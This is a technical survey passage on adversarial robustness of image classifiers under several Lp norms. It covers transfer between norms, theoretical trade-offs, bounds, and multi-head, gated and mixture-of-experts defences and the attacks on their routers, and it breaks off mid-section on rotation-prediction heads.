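Measured robustness often extends much further than the inequalities between norms guarantee. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a separate ResNet-18 against each norm. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the L-infinity-trained network classified 59.7% of images correctly, not far below the L2-trained network's 68.7%. At an L1 budget of 12, it classified only 6.3% correctly, compared with 59.5% for the L1-trained network. The inequalities guarantee almost nothing in either case, so they can't explain why robustness carried over much better to L2 than to L1.

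Volume is also a poor guide to whether robustness carries over. L-infinity robustness may not cover most L1 attacks, even though in high dimensions most of the L1 ball (the set of perturbations within an L1 budget) lies inside the L-infinity cube. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, Croce and Hein (2019) checked where attacks end up, using ordinarily trained networks on four datasets and fairly small budgets. None of the L1 adversarial examples lay inside the cube, and none of the L-infinity ones lay inside the L1 ball. On CIFAR-10, 16% of the L2 examples lay inside the cube.

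The cube may still have contained adversarial examples within the L1 budget, but nothing confined the attack's search to it. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much an attack could change any single value. They ran three L1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. With limits of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. In 11 of the 18 combinations, a limit of 8/255 or less was enough to keep at least 95%. The limit had to apply during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation was up to 88 percentage points less successful.

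So ordinary networks are often weak against both concentrated and spread-out changes. Adversarially trained networks responded less uniformly to the limit, as one would expect if training had protected them against some kinds of change but not others.

### Why L1 and L-infinity robustness together give more

Robustness to two norms at once can imply more than the two guarantees taken separately. The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Let $w$ be the list of weights and $m$ the margin, meaning the change in the sum that would flip the label. The best attack depends on the norm:

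- An L-infinity attacker moves every value by $\epsilon_\infty$ in the harmful direction and changes the sum by $\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$.
- An L1 attacker spends everything on the value with the largest weight and changes the sum by $\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$.
- An L2 attacker changes each value in proportion to its weight and changes the sum by $\epsilon_2\|w\|_2$.

If the classifier resists the L-infinity and L1 attackers, then $\|w\|_1 \le m/\epsilon_\infty$ and $\|w\|_\infty \le m/\epsilon_1$. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, in absolute values, so

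$$\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}.$$

The L2 attacker needs a budget of at least $m/\|w\|_2$, which is no smaller than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. For an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this lower bound is about 0.61, above the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein proved the exact value for every intermediate norm. For L2 it is

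$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. Here the ratio is 382.5, so $\alpha = 0.5$ and the radius is 0.614. (The 2021 paper prints 0.6178, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.) The linear classifier that only just meets this guarantee has 382 equal weights, one weight half as large, and zeros everywhere else.

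Their proof is geometric. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so if the L1 ball and the L-infinity cube both lie entirely on one side of it, every point on a straight line between them does too. These points form the convex hull of the two sets, the shape that a tight wrapping around both would enclose. The largest L2 ball that fits inside this hull has a radius of 0.614.

Without the points in between, the guarantee is much weaker. The smallest perturbation outside both sets has an L2 length of only 0.218. It changes one value by just over 8/255 and every other value by about 1/255. However, this perturbation can't fool a linear classifier that is robust to both norms. Such a classifier resists changes of 8/255 to every value at once, so changes of about 1/255 can move an input only about an eighth of the way to the decision boundary.

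The argument fails when the decision boundary bends, as a deep network's can. A network could be correct throughout both sets and still be wrong in a small region between them, as little as 0.218 from the image. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, are linear within patches, so the exact guarantee applies only within the patch that contains the image. The L1 and L-infinity radii are then the distances from the image to the nearest edge of that patch or to the decision boundary, whichever is closer.

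Training for large patches is possible but lowers accuracy. Croce and Hein did it in 2019 with a small CIFAR-10 network and reduced budgets of 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 2 for L1. They could prove that the network classified 35.4% of the test images correctly under all three norms, but its clean accuracy was only 53.0%. A network of the same design, adversarially trained on all three norms, had a clean accuracy of 64.6% and classified 42.9% of the images correctly under the attacks they tried, but they couldn't certify its answer under all three norms for any of the images.

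Ordinary deep networks seem to behave roughly as the linear theory predicts. In 2021, Croce and Hein fine-tuned one L-infinity-trained network with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two budgets stayed the same, so the L2 radius guaranteed by the convex hull of the two attack sets did too, while the radius guaranteed by the sets alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Accuracy under L2 attacks was similar for all pairs, so the convex hull was the better predictor, though they tested only one small architecture on one dataset. Methods that train only on the L1 and L-infinity extremes also build on this result.

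Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already searched the space between the two sets with a mixed attack. It uses a share $\beta$ of the L-infinity budget and $1-\beta$ of the L1 budget on the same image, and the resulting perturbations make up exactly the convex hull of the two sets. Mixing gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. It slightly lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms, from 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one norm for each image to 58.0% when the attacker could mix.

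Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts of the image lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this mixture can be stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier. Robustness to each of two attacks may therefore not carry over to their combination, even when the network has trained on both.

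### A model in which one kind of robustness excludes another

The linear case also suggests that resisting L-infinity attacks can conflict with resisting L1 attacks. A linear classifier needs a small total weight to resist L-infinity attacks, which it can achieve by relying on a few informative values. Resisting L1 attacks requires that no single weight be large, which favours spreading the weight over many values. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, linear or not, can resist both types of attack on a simple artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced.

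Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

- One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- The $d$ weak features, $x_1$ to $x_d$, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to the fractional part above).

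Each weak feature contains almost no information about the label, but their sum is very informative. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, $\eta$ is about 0.036. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is right 95% of the time. No L-infinity perturbation below 1 changes its prediction, but an L1 attacker can flip $x_0$ with a budget of 2. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, and an L1 budget of 2 barely changes the sum. But an L-infinity attacker who moves every weak feature by $2\eta$, or 0.072, reverses the sign of their averages, and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

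Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both attacks, even by combining the two kinds of feature. With an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and an L1 budget of 2, any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

The proof compares two attacked examples. The L-infinity attacker takes a positive example and shifts its weak features so that they look negative. The L1 attacker takes a negative example and flips its strong feature so that it looks positive. Both then have a positive-looking strong feature and negative-looking weak ones, and they follow exactly the same distribution. Their correct labels are opposite, so any increase in a classifier's accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount.

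Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier outputs $+1$ on these inputs, and $q$ the probability that it outputs $+1$ on the reverse combination, with a negative-looking strong feature and positive-looking weak ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_\infty = \tfrac12(1 + p - q), \qquad \text{accuracy}_1 = \tfrac12(1 + q - p),$$

and the sum is exactly 1. These are only two particular perturbations, and attackers who use their budgets better can only lower the accuracies. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ already gets 50% under each attack, so no classifier has a better average than one that ignores its input.

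A similar theorem covers L-infinity noise combined with rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and a spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can fail when the attacker moves it among the weak ones, while a classifier that ignores it is vulnerable to L-infinity noise. The average error is at least $1/2$ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the two kinds of robustness are only approximately mutually exclusive.

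### Do real images fit the model?

The proof requires two attacks that make examples of opposite classes indistinguishable. It therefore assumes that the data contain only two kinds of evidence about the label, and that each attacker has just enough budget to reverse one of them. The argument would fail if a third feature survived both attacks or if the budgets were smaller. Photographs have shapes, textures and colours that overlap in complicated ways, and nobody has shown that the usual budgets can reverse any complete set of them. Tramèr and Boneh describe the distributions used in the proof as much simpler than real data.

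Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a much milder conflict. The budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1:

| Trained on | L-infinity accuracy | L1 accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The stronger of the two for each image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the theorem applied here, the accuracies under the two norms could not add up to more than 100% in any row, but in the last row they add up to 128.2%. Tramèr and Boneh used L1 attacks that later turned out to be weak, so the L1 figures may be somewhat too high. But the sum can exceed 100% even with stronger attacks and larger budgets. The largest network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned in 2021 correctly classified 54.3% of images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 58.3% at an L1 budget of 12, a total of 112.6%.

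The overlap between the images that resist each attack also doesn't fit the model. If robustness to one norm excluded robustness to the other, many images would resist one attack but not the other. In the last row of the table, only 1.4% of images resist the L1 attack but not the L-infinity attack, and 4.6% do the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

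The network trained on both norms still scores 5.3 points below the L-infinity specialist and 3.7 points below the L1 specialist. These experiments can't show whether the images make this gap unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the problem was generalising to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. More data or a better training method might narrow the gap, though neither could in the theoretical model.

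On MNIST, a network can learn a defence that works for one norm only. Most pixels in these images are pure black or white. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 had learned thresholds, with some units staying at zero until a pixel rises above 0.3. An L-infinity attacker can't raise a black pixel past that point, but an L1 or L2 attacker can by concentrating the change on fewer pixels.

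The thresholds also mask gradients. A black pixel's gradient through those units is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient-based attack which pixels to brighten. Under L2 PGD with a budget of 2, the network appeared to classify 78.1% of images correctly, but an attack that doesn't use gradients cut this to 14.0%. With all the L1 attacks combined, its accuracy was 12.1%, no better than the 12.4% of an ordinarily trained network. Robustness failed to transfer here because the network relied on a shortcut suited to black-and-white digits, not because of a general rule about norms.

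*TaFD* (2026) extends the theory beyond norms and rotations to colour transforms. It uses the gradient of the loss to analyse how these conflict with Lp perturbations, in order to explain why training on both together can make a network worse. The analysis is first-order, meaning it treats the loss as a straight line near the image, so it is most reliable for small changes, whereas colour transforms can be large.

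### A bound based on how far features move

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, bound how much worse a network can do under an unseen attack, whatever the data. Their "source" is the threat model used in training, and their "target" is a larger threat model that contains it. For example, to study transfer from L-infinity to L2, they need a target that allows both kinds of attack.

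Let $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the sets of altered images that the source and target allow for an image $x$. For a network $f$, let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the average loss when an attacker picks the worst image from each set. The network has two parts: a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns that list into a score for each class. The variation of $h$ over the target is

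$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

In words, find the two permitted versions of an image whose features are farthest apart, measure the distance between them, and average this over all images. The bound is then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\rho$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the scores, and $\sigma$ is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the features.

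The proof compares the worst image in the target set with any image in the source set. Both belong to the target set, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. Multiplying that maximum by $\sigma$ gives a limit on the difference in scores, and multiplying that limit by $\rho$ gives a limit on the difference in loss.

The bound predicts that robustness carries over when the new attack can't move the features far. Low variation alone doesn't make a network good, though, because a feature extractor that gives the same output for every image has zero variation but can't be used to classify them.

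A defender who doesn't know the target can't measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore ask whether the variation over the source, which the defender can estimate, limits the variation over the target. They prove that it does for suitable linear feature extractors and Lp norms, but not for deep networks. Instead, they measured both quantities on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source and found the lowest straight line through zero that lay above all the points. Its slope is the largest ratio of target variation to source variation that they saw:

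| Source | Target adds | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.14 |
| L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 16.12 |

Adding L2 perturbations to an L-infinity source didn't increase the variation, while adding L-infinity perturbations to an L2 source increased it up to sixteenfold. This fits the asymmetry in Croce and Hein's 2021 results. Their L-infinity-trained network got 59.7% right under L2 attacks, while their L2-trained network got 27.3% right under L-infinity attacks.

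As a forecast of the actual loss, the bound does much worse. Dai and colleagues compared its predictions with measured losses for adversarially trained networks, including under StAdv, the warping attack:

| Source | Target | Predicted limit on loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 |
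| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| L2, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 |

In the second row, for example, the source loss is 0.93 and the source variation is 4.90. Since $\rho$ is $\sqrt2$ and $\sigma$ is 1, the limit is $0.93 + \sqrt2 \times 1.72 \times 4.90$, or about 12.85.

None of these limits guarantees any robust accuracy, because a network with an average loss just above 0.69 can still get every attacked image wrong. This happens if it gives the correct class a probability just under one half on each image. Training the network to keep its variation low brought the limits closer to the measured losses, but the lowest limit was still 1.16.

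That lowest prediction was also too low, since the measured loss was 1.51. The fourth row of the table has the same problem on a smaller scale. No loss can exceed a valid upper bound, so something in the calculation must have been underestimated. It was probably the variation, because a gradient search for the two most distant feature lists may stop short of the true maximum. In practice, the estimated bound can be too loose to help, and it can also fall below the measured loss.

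The first row shows one reason the bound is loose. Adding L2 perturbations to the L-infinity source didn't raise the measured loss, yet the bound allowed an increase of 6.93. The variation counts every movement of the features within the target set, including movements that the source attack could already cause and that the network has trained on. Dai and colleagues prove a tighter version that counts only the distance from each target image's features to those of the nearest source image. This distance is zero when the target adds nothing new, but computing it requires the target attack, which a defender facing an unseen attack doesn't have.

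## Does a second classification head make a network more robust?

A second classification head raised robust accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 but roughly doubled the parameters and training time. On CIFAR-100, the gain almost disappeared under AutoAttack. Both tests used only the norm and budget of the training attack, so they can't show whether the extra head helps against unseen attacks. Some related designs give each kind of perturbation its own branch. In tests that left one norm out of training, such networks did worse than a plain network under L2 attacks and about as well under L1 attacks. Attackers can also target the part of these networks that chooses the branch.

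### Why two heads might help

The idea of adding a second head came from a drop in robustness during long training runs. In *Dual Head Adversarial Training*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used TRADES to train WideResNet-34-10, a wide image classifier common in this research, on CIFAR-10. The network's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) came after 76 epochs, or passes through the training images, and had a robust accuracy of 55.88% under 40-step PGD. After 15 more epochs, robust accuracy was down to 53.52%.

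The two checkpoints also had different weaknesses. PGD found visibly different perturbations for the same image, and a perturbation made for one checkpoint didn't always cause the same error in the other. The same was true of networks trained with different TRADES weights. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the perturbations made for two such networks, the attack became much weaker. They reasoned that a network combining both would be harder to fool than either.

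A linear example shows how this could work. Suppose two linear classifiers of a two-value image have weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the same margin $m$. An L-infinity attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change either classifier's sum by up to $4\epsilon$, so each resists budgets up to $m/4$. Averaging the classifiers cancels the weights on which they disagree, leaving (3, 0). The margin is still $m$, but the attacker can change the sum by only $3\epsilon$, so the average resists budgets up to $m/3$, a third more.

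However, the benefit depends on the attack's norm. In this example, the L2 budget that the average resists is only about 5% larger. The L1 budget is no larger, because an L1 attacker uses only the largest weight, which both classifiers share. A gain under L-infinity attacks may therefore not carry over to other norms.

### How Dual Head Adversarial Training works

Both heads learn the same ten labels, unlike auxiliary heads that learn another task, such as predicting rotation. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, training had three stages:

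1. Train an ordinary network with TRADES, using a weight $1/\lambda$ of 6, and keep the best checkpoint. This is the main head.
2. Freeze the first convolutional layer and the first of the three blocks of layers. Attach a second copy of everything after that point and train it for 76 epochs with a weight of 3, which puts more emphasis on clean accuracy.
3. Freeze both heads and train a small network for 15 epochs to merge their outputs, again with TRADES but with a weight of 2.

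The merging network receives ten class scores from each head. Eight filters combine the two heads' scores for the same class, and sixteen more compare the results for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes. A final layer turns these comparisons into ten new scores. The pairwise comparisons are meant to detect typical confusions, such as when attacks often cause one particular class to be mistaken for another.

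All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 84.97% | 55.88% | 53.08% |
| Second head, $1/\lambda = 3$ | 86.45% | 53.17% | 50.31% |
| Merged | 86.78% | 59.31% | 55.38% |

The merged network beats both heads in every column, so it does more than trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tried six other pairings, including two checkpoints from the same run and heads trained with other methods. In all seven cases, the merged network beat its main head under AutoAttack, by 0.55 to 2.61 points. Merging the checkpoints from epochs 76 and 91 gained 1.19 points with 1.4 times the training time of TRADES, compared with 2.2 times for the network in the table.

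The accuracies are slightly too high because the best checkpoints were chosen using 1,000 test images. The main head alone benefits from the same choice, though, so this probably explains little of the difference.

A bigger concern is whether the attacks were strong enough for a merged network. Its gain over the main head is 3.4 points under PGD but 2.3 under AutoAttack. One of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 53.10% for the main head and 56.84% for the merged network. The full set of four attacks lowered these figures by another 0.02 and 1.46 points, respectively. The difference is small, but it suggests that a single gradient-based attack misses more adversarial examples on the merged network.

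*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) combined classifiers that each separate only two classes, and found that their gradients pointed in different directions, which made it hard for gradient-based attacks to find effective perturbations. Some of the gain from merging two heads could likewise come from making adversarial examples harder to find rather than reducing their number. An attack designed for two heads could test this, for example by targeting the heads' scores directly and skipping the merging network. Jiang and colleagues report no such attack.

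### CIFAR-100

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the main head was a ResNet-34 and the second a smaller head based on ResNet-18. "Standard" here means the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, one head | 58.13% | 27.59% | 26.18% |
| TRADES, two heads | 59.57% | 28.91% | 26.36% |
| Standard, one head | 60.48% | 24.48% | 23.31% |
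| Standard, two heads | 61.39% | 25.67% | 23.32% |

A gain of more than a percentage point under PGD shrinks to 18 images in 10,000 with TRADES, and to a single image with standard training, so the PGD figures alone would have been misleading. The clean accuracy gain remains. The experiment changed the dataset, the architecture and the size of the second head together, so it can't show which of them matters.

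Jiang and colleagues also hoped that one head could provide clean accuracy and the other robustness. They added a second head trained with TRADES to a main head with no adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy was 73.86% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.65%, compared with 58.13% and 26.18% for TRADES alone. The robust second head didn't make up for a main head and shared layers that weren't robust. Training the main head with a weak, two-step attack gave intermediate results of 68.72% clean and 20.30% robust accuracy.

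### Is it better than an ensemble or a wider network?

The second head is a copy of nearly the whole network, so the CIFAR-10 model has about 1.95 times the parameters of WideResNet-34-10. An ordinary ensemble, which averages the outputs of two separate networks, would have twice the parameters, so sharing the first block saves very few. The natural comparison would be with two complete networks trained at TRADES weights of 6 and 3, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one.

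They claim a much larger improvement from the second head than from using WideResNet-34-20 (about four times the parameters) or WideResNet-106-8 (about 2.3 times), but they give no accuracies for those networks. Their results support the narrower claim that a second set of layers and a merging stage improve on a single network of half the size. The two-headed design still has a practical advantage, since a defender can add the second head to an existing network and switch it off when clean accuracy matters more.

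### A branch for each kind of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on several perturbation types is usually somewhat less accurate under each than a network trained on that type alone. Separate branches might avoid this loss of accuracy. The simplest version duplicates only the normalisation layers, which most image classifiers use to keep their internal values on a steady scale. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images, and afterwards it uses averages stored during training.

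Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, found that clean images and L1, L2 and L-infinity adversarial examples produce clearly different averages in many layers. One stored set therefore fits none of them well. Their method keeps four sets, one for each type of input. During training, each image goes through the branch for its known type. In use, nobody tells the network what type of perturbation an image contains, so a small classifier called a gate estimates it at each layer. Leaving out a learned rescaling, the layer's output is

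$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $g_k$ is the gate's confidence in type $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the stored mean and standard deviation for that type. The branches share all the other weights of the main network, and there is only one classification head. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses a similar structure for video recognition, with one branch for clean videos and one for each perturbation type used in training.

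Liu and colleagues compared their gated network with others of the same design, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. The budgets were 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity. MSD is a way of training one network on all three norms by trying a step for each norm at every stage of the attack and keeping the most harmful:

| Trained on | Clean | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 84.3% | 22.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
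| L2 | 87.9% | 34.2% | 51.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| L-infinity | 84.2% | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% |
| All three, MSD | 79.1% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| All three, gated | 80.7% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

There are several reasons to doubt the gated network's lead of more than ten points in union accuracy. The network beats every specialist on the specialist's own norm, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce the compromise between norms. At least one specialist, the L1 network, was also badly trained. Its accuracy was 70.3% under L1 PGD, the attack used to train it, but only 22.4% under a different L1 attack.

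The gated network also shows a warning sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 56.0% under a one-step L-infinity attack but 58.1% under a 1,000-step PGD attack, although more steps should do more damage. AutoAttack's four parts each left at least 58.9% accuracy, but together they left 50.9%, so each part failed on many images where another succeeded. The gap was smaller for the TRADES network, where the strongest single part left 47.4% and all four left 45.1%. Liu and colleagues list the L-infinity-trained network at 42.3% under the full AutoAttack but 39.0% under Square Attack, one of its parts, which is impossible if both figures cover the same images.

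Their L1 attacks also predate the exact projection that made L1 attacks much stronger. Using stronger attacks and nearly the same budgets, Croce and Hein measured union accuracies of about 42% for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with MSD or with their own method, and just over 51% for the very large WideResNet-70-16. ResNet-20 is much smaller than either, so its 48.7% is best treated as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with the stronger attacks.

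### What happens when one norm has no branch

Liu and colleagues also trained gated networks on two norms and tested them on the third, the closest any of these studies comes to testing an unseen attack. They used PGD for all three norms:

| ResNet-20 trained on | L1 accuracy | L2 accuracy | L-infinity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, gated | 58.5% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
| L1 and L-infinity, gated | 57.4% | 41.8% | 57.2% |
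| L2 and L-infinity, gated | 40.9% | 65.4% | 56.8% |

Without L2 training, the gated network's L2 accuracy falls from 69.5% to 41.8%. An ordinary network with no adversarial training got 32.1% under the same attack, so some robustness carries over. But a plain ResNet-20 trained only on L-infinity perturbations got 60.4%, so adding L1 training and gates made the network considerably less accurate under the unseen L2 attack.

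The L1 training could be responsible, since a network trained on L1 alone got only 19.8%. But Croce and Hein's ResNet-18, fine-tuned on just L1 and L-infinity perturbations with no gates, classified 68.1% of images correctly at the same L2 budget, under stronger attacks. The networks differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gates, but it makes them the likelier cause. No branch is dedicated to L2 perturbations, so the gates have to divide an image with one among branches whose stored averages suit other inputs. A single set of weights that has to handle both L1 and L-infinity seems to cope better with L2, which lies between them.

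The gated network trained without L1 attacks scored 40.9% against them, only slightly better than the 39.8% scored by a plain ResNet-20 trained on L2 perturbations alone.

### Sending each image to a specialist

Another design uses whole networks as branches. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built PROTECTOR, a two-stage system. A classifier identifies the perturbation type, and the system passes the image to a network adversarially trained on that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR's union accuracy across the three norms beat earlier defences by more than five points. They also extended it to spatial and recolouring attacks.

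An attacker can try to make the system send an image to the wrong specialist. If the attacker always succeeded, each image would go to the network that handled its perturbation worst, and the system would be no more robust than its weakest specialist. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the network trained on L1 perturbations misclassified every image under L-infinity attacks.

Maini and colleagues argue that fooling both stages is difficult, and prove on a toy task that the attacker faces a trade-off. For example, an L1 attacker with a budget of 12 could try to reach the L-infinity specialist by making the perturbation look like L-infinity noise, with small changes spread across the image. But spread over all 3,072 values, the budget allows a change of only 1/255 to each, and that specialist was trained to resist 8/255. Concentrating the change would make it more harmful but also easier to recognise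 as an L1 attack.

Perturbations can also fall between these extremes. The same budget is enough to change about 95 values by 32/255 each. That is four times the change the L-infinity specialist was trained to resist, but the perturbation is still spread over many values. How well the trade-off protects a real system depends on how the type classifier treats these intermediate perturbations.

A new perturbation type is a further problem because there is no specialist for it and no label to train the first stage. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) presents a defence for graph data, such as networks of linked documents, that doesn't need these labels. It treats strong disagreement among the specialists about a node as a sign of tampering, and trains the router, which chooses among them, to rely less on the specialists that agree. This could in principle work for unfamiliar attacks too, but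 it requires at least one specialist that the attack doesn't fool.

### Attacks on the choice of branch

Liu and colleagues tested their gates in two ways. They first took finished adversarial examples and altered them further to make the gates misjudge the perturbation type. This made the gates less accurate, and the first gate's accuracy on L1 examples fell from 85.2% to 48.2%. But the network still classified between 71.4% and 73.2% of the images correctly, compared with 58.5% to 69.5% under ordinary PGD. Because the attack did less damage than the standard one, the result is weak evidence that the defence is robust. The attack was designed to fool the gates and had no reward for making the final label wrong.

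They also fixed one branch by hand, generated adversarial examples through it and tested them on the full network. On MNIST, these examples did at most about as much damage as ordinary PGD. They did not pursue both goals together in either test, although the trade-off described by Maini and colleagues requires doing so.

Recent work on branches mostly uses mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each input to one of several sub-networks, called experts. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) measured the robustness of the router and the experts separately under 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. The router's robust accuracy stayed above 50% on both datasets tested, while the experts' was low. However, an attacker can still use the router to send an input to the least robust expert.

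In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested an attack of this kind on their own defence. They train one network on L1 perturbations and another on L-infinity perturbations, then find a curve between the two sets of weights along which every network is fairly robust. They choose four networks from this curve, the best on clean images and the best under each of the three norms. These four networks supply the experts in the three layers that matter most for robustness, and the other layers are shared. On CIFAR-100, the defence reached 18.23% union accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, an earlier method based on such curves.

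Their targeted attack stays within an L-infinity budget and maximises

$$L_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{route}}.$$

The first term rises as the L1 expert's answer gets worse, and the second as the router becomes more likely to choose that expert. Zhang and Wang varied how far a candidate expert's accuracy under its worst norm could fall below the best available. A larger allowance admits more specialised experts:

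| Dataset | Allowance | Clean | L-infinity AutoAttack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 58.34% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 62.73% | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 73.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 73.84% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

The more specialised experts rank higher on both datasets under AutoAttack, but lower under the targeted attack. On ImageNet-100, one network seemed to classify 47.53% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but the targeted attack showed that the true figure was at most 15.67%. The router picks a single expert, and this all-or-nothing choice provides no useful gradient for an attack to follow, which is probably why AutoAttack missed so many errors. The targeted attack instead uses the router's underlying scores, which change gradually.

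Zhang and Wang therefore recommend the two-point allowance, but this limits the specialisation that separate experts were meant to provide. Even then, the targeted attack removes the advantage on CIFAR-100. An image misclassified under this attack also fails the union test, so union accuracy can't exceed 14.58%, which is below both MSD and ERMC. On ImageNet-100 the corresponding limit is 38.18%, still slightly above ERMC's 37.52%. These limits could fall further, because the attack used only one route, from L-infinity perturbations to the L1 expert.

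## Does an extra head with a different task help against unseen attacks?

There is little evidence that an extra head with a different task helps against unseen attacks. Researchers have added heads that predict rotation, recognise attacked images or estimate depth. Each has raised accuracy under some attacks, but most of those attacks used the same norm as the training attack. The most promising result on unseen norms, from a method called DIAL, mainly reflects higher clean accuracy. Some of the other gains disappeared under stronger attacks.

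Unlike the second head in Dual Head Adversarial Training, a head with a different task is usually needed only during training. The defender can remove it afterward, so the finished classifier is no larger and an attacker faces an ordinary network.

### Rotation prediction

Hendrycks and colleagues attached a rotation head to the last feature layer of a small WideResNet. They chose rotation because predicting it depends on shape. A network may be able to recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but it needs the animal's shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. Having to learn shapes might make the network rely less on texture.

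With $x'$ for the attacked image, the training loss is

$$L_{CE}\big(y,\,p(y\mid x')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r} L_{CE}\big(r,\,p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid R_r(x'))\big),$$

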